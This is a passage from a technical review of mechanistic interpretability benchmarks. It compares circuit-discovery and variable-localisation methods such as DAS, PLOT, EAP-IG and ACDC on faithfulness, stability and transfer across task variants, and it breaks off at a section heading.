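MIB's predictions assume that the model answers correctly, and the evaluator discards the pairs where it doesn't. To see what this leaves out, Muratore and Mathis trained on all 2,241 questions in the ARC Easy set they used, of which Gemma-2 answers 79.7% correctly. They compared four training targets on 589 new pairs of questions. After each swap, they checked whether the model gave the answer it had given to the source question, even when that answer was wrong, as it was for 111 of the pairs.

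| Training target | Follows the model, all pairs | Follows the model when it is wrong | MIB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities for all four options | 94.8% | 85.9% | 70.03 |
| Model's top answer and its probability | 95.2% | 84.7% | 69.95 |
| Model's top answer only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 68.27 |
| Correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% | 71.45 |

Training on correct answers gives the highest MIB score but follows the model's mistakes least well. When the correct answer is the third option but the model answers with the second, the method learns to find "third option" in a hidden vector that may not contain it. The directions it learns therefore describe both the task and the model.

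The MIB scores of 71.45 and 70.03 each varied by more than a point between training runs, so these methods may be tied on the benchmark. The gap between 72.1% and 85.9% is much larger than the variation between runs. At the least, MIB scores don't reflect a clear improvement in following what the model actually does, which matters to researchers using these methods to understand a model's errors.

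The second row suggests that most of the improvement comes from using a target that preserves the model's confidence. Gemma-2 gives its top option an average probability of only 0.78 on questions it answers correctly, and a target that treats every answer as certain omits this uncertainty.

### Searching fewer places

DAS has to train separately in every place that might hold the variable. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) try to find the right place first. They swap each variable in the causal model and record how the model's output changes, then do the same for each candidate part of the network. A variable and a part that produce similar changes probably correspond. To match them all at once, they use optimal transport, a mathematical method that here pairs variables with parts so that the total difference between their recorded changes is as small as possible.

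Researchers can search over whole layers first, then within the most promising one. They can use the result directly as the set of features to swap, or use it to choose where to train DAS. Chang and colleagues tested both on MCQA with Gemma-2, averaging over five runs.

| Method | Position | Letter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 510 |
| DAS where PLOT points | 88.1% | 86.9% | 25 |
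| PLOT alone, principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 68 |
| DBM, principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 15 |
| DBM, SAE features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 15 |
| DBM, raw dimensions | 78.8% | 66.1% | 14 |

Using PLOT to guide DAS reduces the running time by a factor of 20 and the average accuracy by about two points, a trade-off many researchers would accept. The case for PLOT alone is weaker, because DBM on principal components has nearly the same accuracy and takes less than a quarter of the time.

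Chang and colleagues' results rank the DBM methods differently from MIB's. For the letter in Gemma-2, raw dimensions average 84% in MIB and principal components 57%, whereas Chang and colleagues found principal components ahead by 28 points. They searched only the last token and used separate data to choose where to intervene, while MIB takes the best of several token positions in each layer and then averages over the layers. The ranking of featurisers therefore depends on where researchers search and how they combine the results.

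### What the leaderboards hold equal

Arad and colleagues left both leaderboards open after the competition, but much of the later work appears only in papers. Muratore and Mathis note that the official leaderboard had no arithmetic entry when they wrote their paper, even though the competition report lists a carry score for the orthogonal version of DAS. Some circuit research still relies on older tests. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, concentrates on GPT-2 and tests whether a new method can reproduce circuits that earlier papers found for IOI and Greater-Than.

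A leaderboard tests every entry on the same examples and counterfactuals, with the same scoring code, but entrants still decide how many source questions to train on, how long to train, how many settings to try and where in the network to search. They don't have to report running times or the variation between runs. To show that a new method is better, its developers would need to give the baseline the same data, training time, tuning and search space, and run both several times.

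A careful rerun may not settle what the baseline's score should be. Muratore and Mathis ran DAS on IOI through the benchmark's own evaluator and got a squared error of 2.93 for the identity of the repeated name, compared with the published 2.08. PSI's error of 3.26 is more than 50% higher than the published error, but only 11% higher than the error from their rerun.

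## Tests of whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

MIB ranks circuit methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they return. If the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness, fairer tuning and more test examples won't fix the ranking. Two studies from 2024 gave reasons to worry that it can, and an experiment published in October 2026 tested this directly.

### One circuit with many scores

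Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took other researchers' published circuits and changed only the testing method. They list six choices that any such test involves, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and which values to substitute for the ablated ones. The seven earlier studies they compared had used seven different combinations of these choices.

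Miller and colleagues' main case is the IOI circuit, which originally scored 87%. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside that set, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. This test matches the original hypothesis best. Using activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads. Averaging over more sentences raised the scores.

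The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives their circuit a much higher score.

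Scores for individual sentences also vary widely. The middle half spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual sentences, and a circuit with a good MIB score can have the same problem.

Some disagreements between ablations are legitimate, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one edge carries only each token's position to the attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues had listed the true edges for zero ablation, which explains why ACDC did much better on this model with zeros than with resampling. With a list made for resampling, ACDC and two other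 methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

On IOI, zero ablation similarly tests for the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences assumes that it does. A researcher can choose between the two on principle, but a principle for how many sentences to average over is harder to find.

### Which published circuits pass stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

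- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** after the researcher ablates the circuit, the rest of the model's performance on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

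They applied these to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found by hand. Two of the four come from very small transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
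| Tracr, fraction of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing the equivalence test can mean very little, because a circuit would fail if its score were always slightly below the model's. It would pass if its score were far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest. The minimality failures have clearer consequences. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Scoring a discovery method by its overlap with these circuits therefore penalises it for leaving out edges that the task may not need.

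The circuits do much better on looser tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found by hand also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

Oddly, when activations were replaced with those from a counterfactual input, ablating only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This may be because replacing everything makes the model process the counterfactual input normally, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two inputs. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

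### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues asked whether, of two circuits of the same size, the one that better reproduces the model's answers has higher faithfulness. Matching the sizes matters because a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the model's behaviour.

They used fourteen tasks. Ten come from InterpBench, and the other four use language models with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters) in GPT-2 small, and Docstring in a four-layer transformer. Each circuit receives two scores:

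- **F**, its faithfulness, measures how close its output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 validation prompts. It is the negative of the KL divergence, so higher is better. Geng and colleagues calculated it with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- **Q**, its held-out performance, is the percentage of answers that match the full model's, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts. They ran each prompt three times, taking the signals outside the circuit from a different prompt each time. For Greater-Than, they instead counted any later year as correct.

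Q always uses resampling, whichever ablation F uses. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, faithfulness misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Ties count as pairs but not as misrankings.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by editing the known ones, to rule out any fault in the discovery methods. Each edit replaced some parts of a circuit with the same number from elsewhere in the model. They replaced from one part to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions at each level. For IOI this gave 180 edited circuits and 16,110 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q from choosing the wrong circuit.

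| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8 points) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

Faithfulness under zero ablation picks the better of two edited Greater-Than circuits, as judged by Q, less than half the time. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates under resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%.

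They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP 30 times on every task, each time with different discovery prompts, and cut the resulting circuits to the size of the known circuit. The next table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. Both circuits in a pair come from the same method.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
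| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but its circuits average 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, so many pairs are nearly equal and hard to rank. Changing the metric made little difference. Across all four methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence and 16.4% with the logit difference.

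### How ablation changes what the circuit computes

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which a circuit's components still compute during the test but receive some of their inputs from an ablation. In the IOI circuit, for example, signals from earlier heads determine where the Name Mover Heads attend. If a proposed circuit leaves out one of those heads, the Name Mover Heads receive a replacement signal and may attend to a different name than they would in the intact model. One circuit can then score higher than another because its components are less affected by the replacements, even if it contains less of the mechanism.

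To test this account, they selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered circuits. In each pair, choosing the wrong circuit lowered Q by at least half a point, and faithfulness ranked that circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They kept the circuits fixed but restored some signals outside them to their values in the intact model.

The search restored the excluded inputs of 80% of the eligible components, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random selections at each level. A restoration counted as a repair if it made the better circuit score higher on both the validation prompts and the held-out ones. The search found repairs for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, a 5% selection was enough, typically affecting one receiving component and 17 connections.

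This shows that the replacement signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because each pair had up to 50 chances to change order and the experiment had no matched random controls. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would help test this. If restoring signals reversed those pairs just as often, the experiment would show only that the rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that a circuit can't compute itself.

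### How much of the misranking is real

Context distortion affects Q too, because Geng and colleagues also ablate everything outside the circuit when they measure it. With mean or zero ablation, F and Q also use different replacement values. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore partly reflects the difference between zero ablation and resampling. Zero ablation requires the circuit to supply even the information that all the prompts share, and a researcher who wanted that could argue that Q is the misleading score.

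The largest losses on InterpBench have a similar weakness. On one task, zero ablation often gave edited circuits higher scores than the known one, and the wrong choices lost an average of 61 points. But components outside an InterpBench circuit can add a constant that the model needs, and zero ablation removes it. The large loss is a good reason to avoid zero ablation on these models, but it is weaker evidence against using it on ordinary language models.

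Comparisons with resampling on both sides are cleaner, but F and Q still measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, which is almost identical but changes the answer. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, which keeps the answer but is far more confident than the model. The first circuit scores better on KL divergence and the second scores better on Q. Someone who wants to explain how the model divides probability between the two names might reasonably prefer the first.

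Most of the losses among discovered circuits are also small. On the language-model tasks under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300 (100 prompts, three runs each). Of the 5,316 pairs, 959 were misranked, and only 36 of those lost five points or more. Many of the other misrankings could come from the choice of prompts or the difference between the two metrics.

The larger losses are harder to dismiss. Among the edited language-model circuits, 333 pairs lost at least five points even with resampling on both sides. That is about 0.7% of all the pairs, similar to the share among the discovered circuits. The error rate must be higher among pairs that differ in Q by at least five points, because many of the other pairs differ too little to lose that much.

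The study is therefore good evidence that a small lead in faithfulness doesn't identify the better circuit. It is weaker evidence that a much worse circuit often scores higher on faithfulness when the ablations match. It also can't show which circuit has the right mechanism, because two circuits can give the same answers in different ways.

### What carries over to MIB

Geng and colleagues didn't test MIB's scores, and their misranking rates don't apply directly to MIB because it takes replacement signals from a fixed counterfactual for each example instead of from random prompts. This makes the comparison more consistent but doesn't remove context distortion. In MIB's IOI task, the replacement signals all favour the wrong name, so a circuit can score well partly by resisting that bias.

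MIB also averages over circuit sizes, so a mistake at one size may cancel out. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in Geng and colleagues' study contain roughly 3% and 0.7% of GPT-2 small's edges, and circuits that small have little weight in MIB's total. The large circuits that dominate the total are probably less distorted, because more of their inputs are intact.

The misranking results are most relevant when methods have similar scores, such as some of MIB's leading methods, which differ by only 0.01 in CMD. A researcher choosing between two such methods could check whether their order holds with a second kind of counterfactual and on new samples of prompts.

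### Reporting several measures together

CircuitKIT, a software toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs, reports several measures instead of one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe six:

- **Patching:** faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its counterfactual values.
- **Ablation:** faithfulness when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit.
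- **Stability:** the overlap between circuits that a method finds on different samples of the data.
- **Robustness:** how far the patching score changes when the researcher rewords or otherwise alters the prompts.
- **Baseline comparison:** the circuit's score against those of random circuits and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
- **Generalisation:** the circuit's score on a related task.

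They ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table shows the first two measures and how many of 15 heads from the published circuit each method ranked among its top 15 components. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two inputs, IBCircuit learns a mask, and CD-T traces each component's contribution without gradients.

| Method | Patching | Ablation (zeros) | Published heads found |
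|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

Patching doesn't distinguish the three versions of EAP, but zero ablation gives them very different scores. CD-T does well on both measures but finds none of the published heads. Its circuit could still be right, because 12 of its top 15 components are MLP blocks and Wang and colleagues searched only attention heads. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to forcing its set of edges into a fixed number of components, not to its search.

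Outperforming random circuits is an easy check to pass. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program to find circuits for many tasks and compared its results with random circuits of the same size. On seven new tasks, the random circuits all had a faithfulness of 0.00. This rules out that any few hundred edges would be faithful, but it can't show which of two good methods is better.

The most useful measure also depends on what the researcher plans to do with the circuit. Seth and colleagues used ten ways of ranking components, including circuit methods, to decide which parts of a three-billion-parameter Llama model to remove. On one question-answering task, higher patching scores went with lower accuracy after removal (rank correlation −0.78). This result covers only one model and one task, and the direction of the relationship varied between tasks in their wider tests.

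Adding measures helps less when they share a weakness. In Geng and colleagues' study, the circuit with the lower Q scored higher on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, all computed from the same ablated runs, in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered language-model circuits. Stability is measured without those runs, but a method can return much the same circuit each time and still do badly under ablation. For EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2, the average overlap between repeated circuits was 0.81, while the score under zero ablation was 0.24.

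## What happens to circuits when the inputs of a task change

The best method differs between MIB's columns, and it can also differ between versions of a single task. In entity binding, a model reads a prompt such as "The coin is in box A and the ring is in box B. Box A contains the" and has to answer "coin". *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested EAP and EAP-IG on this task in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1, varying the number of boxes. It kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness with MIB's formula on new prompts with the same number of boxes.

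| Boxes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| EAP | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

EAP seems to fail completely with two boxes, but the methods are tied with five or six. Even the two-box result is uncertain, because EAP scored 0.49 in another of the paper's experiments with the same model, number of boxes and circuit size. The scores may differ because the experiments used different samples of prompts. A ranking based on one version of a task and one sample of prompts could therefore change with a different version or sample.

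### One circuit for two tasks

Methods like EAP-IG average each edge's score over the dataset, so they return one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. To test the effect of this, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, half additions and half two-box questions, and compared the result with circuits of the same size found on each task alone.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
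|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to solve them in different ways. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, but its edges also suggest separate mechanisms: 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores might conclude instead that one mechanism handles both tasks.

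The circuit's size probably helps, because five per cent of this model's edges is about 80,000, enough to include the strongest edges of both tasks. A much smaller circuit might have to leave out most of one mechanism.

With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit worked on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair, with a lowest score of 0.46. With EAP, it worked on both in seven of nine combinations. For the pair of addition and entity binding, though, EAP's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly represented addition. High faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out that a circuit mixes tasks, and mixing doesn't require the tasks to have equal shares of the dataset. In GPT-2 small, a dataset with only 30% IOI sentences gave a circuit that was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone.

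### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

A model might use several mechanisms for prompts that a researcher treats as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants were harder, some used different wording, and some replaced names like Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, and the variants in each pair differed by a single kind of change.

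For each pair, they tested the circuit from variant *i* on prompts from variant *j* and calculated its shortfall:

shortfall = f(circuit from *j*, tested on *j*) − f(circuit from *i*, tested on *j*)

A small shortfall could be due to the choice of the 200 test prompts. To allow for this, they drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and measured the difference in the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit between the two. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as that variant's noise floor. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the higher of the two variants' floors.

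For example, Llama-3.1 read lists of eight boxes and answered questions about either the first box or the last. On last-box questions, the last-box circuit scored 0.91 and the first-box circuit 0.52, a shortfall of 0.39. On first-box questions, the first-box circuit scored 0.97 and the last-box circuit 0.79, a shortfall of 0.18. Both shortfalls exceeded the floor of about 0.12, so the transfer failed in both directions.

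Circuits transferred both ways in 43 of the 136 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7. Four of those seven pairs were on IOI and three on entity binding.

Rai and colleagues treat the two-way failures as their best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen-2.5, the last-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-box circuit. This counts as a failure because the 5.9-point shortfall is just above the floor of 5.3, but many researchers would be happy with 0.92.

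The noise floor comes from resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it also doesn't account for the different circuit that EAP-IG might have returned from another 600 prompts of the same kind. For ordinary IOI in Llama-3.1, the EAP-IG circuit scored 1.06 in the mixing experiment and 0.90 in the transfer experiment, a difference of 16 points, while the floors for IOI in this model are all below 5. Some of the 86 one-way failures may therefore have little to do with the change of variant.

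### Grouping the prompts first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each list to 20 numbers, cluster the compressed lists, and run the usual discovery method on each cluster.

Clustering worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. The clusters' circuits showed a clear boundary between the two variants in four of these pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The algorithm was also given the number of clusters in advance in these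 within-task tests. Clustering can therefore give a researcher reason to suspect that a dataset mixes mechanisms, but it can't reliably show how many there are.

### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training data, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. In each condition, they ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

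Circuits were compared by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, but circuits from two samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

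Testing what the edges do gives stronger evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were also nearly as accurate as the full circuits. In every model above 70 million parameters, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit.

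They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands, and the model gave the other prompt's answer as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the vector may already contain the answer.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. In six of them, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated samples of the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

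Some results on the copying task were asymmetrical. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but the reverse transfer reached only 72%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Rai and colleagues' rule might well count this as a one-way failure, even though the mechanism appears to be the same. Size can't explain the one-way failures Rai and colleagues found, because they kept the same share of edges in every circuit. However, one variant may still need more of a shared mechanism than another.

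Their data also include circuits that differ in structure but work equally well. In Llama-3.1, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers have an overlap of 0.36, lower than in six of the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's task. Yet both circuits score 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums.

The two studies are therefore compatible, because neither different edges nor high faithfulness can establish whether a model uses one mechanism or several. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative, especially when the shortfall is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of circuit discovery. Addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1 easily meet that condition, but many of the variant pairs may not.

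### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result of such a test depends on which edges the evaluator leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation preserves normal signals only on the selected edges, while source-level evaluation preserves them on all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one is selected. Under source-level evaluation, selecting one edge from a first-layer head in GPT-2 small would therefore preserve hundreds of others.

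Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy for the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model. The complete ACDC circuits in the largest model averaged 88% at edge level, so the looser source-level test made an incomplete circuit look better than the complete ones.

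Source-level evaluation also can't distinguish between two circuits that select different edges from the same heads, because it restores every edge from those heads. It is a reasonable way to test a list of components if the reported circuit size includes every edge left intact, as it does in MIB. The score becomes misleading when a researcher reports size at edge level and accuracy at source level.

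### New samples and new wording

Discovery methods can return different circuits even when the kind of prompt stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 when they resampled the same dataset by bootstrapping, 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

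This order is surprising, because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate the variation between new samples. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, compared with 30% and 15% in the other two. The three experiments may therefore differ in more than how the prompts were chosen.

Some of the paper's largest differences come from very small circuits. On IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of the method produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.07. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on more than two thirds of the prompts, so neither was a good circuit.

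Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. EAP's estimates of these effects often had a standard deviation larger than their average, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies.

They tentatively suggest counting a circuit as stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model would probably fail, since circuits from separate samples of one band overlapped by 0.39. But across the five Pythia models, circuits were on average 99–102% as accurate on another sample's prompts as on their own. The 0.8 threshold is useful for someone who wants to interpret individual edges, but it would be a poor way to rank methods because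 it can reject circuits that work equally well.

A better scoring rule can remove some of the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), a modification of EAP-IG. For each step between the counterfactual and original inputs, CEAP multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient for that step, then adds the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient.

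If an activation goes from 0 to 3 in one step and from 3 to 4 in the next, and the output rises by the same amount in the first step but stays flat in the second, the gradients are 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, the actual change in the output. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did overall.

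Changes of wording are harder to handle. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared them across sentence templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But this argument relies mainly on low overlap, and the copying experiments show that circuits with different edges can do the same job. In a more direct example, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made singular verbs more likely on another prompt. Testing circuits across all the templates would show how common such failures are.

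### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness can also vary widely between single prompts, because the same error changes it more when the model's scores on the original and counterfactual inputs are close. Wu and colleagues measure this with unfaithfulness, U, the distance of faithfulness from 1. In an invented example, the circuit's score change differs from the model's by 0.20 on each of two prompts. On the first, the model's score changes by 0.80 between the two inputs and the circuit's by 0.60, so U is 0.25. On the second, the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, so U is 20.

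For one prompt in Wu and colleagues' study, U was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. Across prompts, U tended to be highest where the model's own change was close to zero, but the gap before division tended to be smaller there. They therefore regard most of this variation as harmless.

MIB averages over prompts before dividing, so a few prompts with tiny changes can't dominate its score, but the average can still be too small. When Rai and colleagues identified boxes by colour instead of letter, the full model and the empty circuit had nearly the same score in Qwen-2.5. The noise floor rose to about 122 points, and they excluded the pair. Also reporting the undivided gap would make such cases easy to spot.

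### Many perfect explanations of one small network

More data can reduce sampling noise but may not reveal a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

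Running every possible circuit as a separate network revealed 85 that always gave the right answer. Interpreting each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, produced an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted its activations.

They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for ways to match them to the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A", but uses different intermediate steps. The search found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, some for each algorithm. A perfect score on a test like MIB's variable track therefore doesn't rule out a different algorithm.

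The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so tests on it have little chance of separating rival explanations. Language tasks have many more inputs, and well-chosen counterfactuals can rule out some explanations. But a harder task can still have many valid circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209.

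Having several working explanations may not matter to someone who wants to predict or control a network, but it is a more serious problem for a benchmark that scores methods by their overlap with one published circuit, because a method can lose points for finding another valid circuit. InterpBench partly avoids this by training its models so that components outside the known circuit don't affect the answer.

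### Building variation into a benchmark

MIB's private test sets use the same kinds of prompts as its public ones. A stricter benchmark would include several variants of each task and test the circuit from each variant on all the others. For IOI, these could include sentences with three people, passive sentences and labels like "Person X". At least one variant should be held out of discovery and tuning, because a circuit found on a mixture of variants can do well on all of them even if the method would fail on others.

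Each method should also run on several fresh samples, and competing methods should use the same ones. Suppose one method has CMD scores of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.04 on three samples, and another has 0.04, 0.07 and 0.05. Their ranges overlap, but the first method is better by 0.01 on every sample. An interval for the difference would show this consistency, which separate intervals could hide. Even a thousand sentences from one template can't show whether the first method is also better on other templates, so the benchmark also needs to report how often the better method changes between variants.

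Repeated runs would take little compute for EAP and its relatives but a lot for slower methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their copying circuits, including the search for thresholds. A benchmark could reduce the compute needed by using smaller models for some of the repeated tests. Their two-rule transformers would suit this because researchers already know that the rules depend on different components, so they could check whether a method separates them when its data contain both.

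## How flexible featurisers can find variables the network does not use

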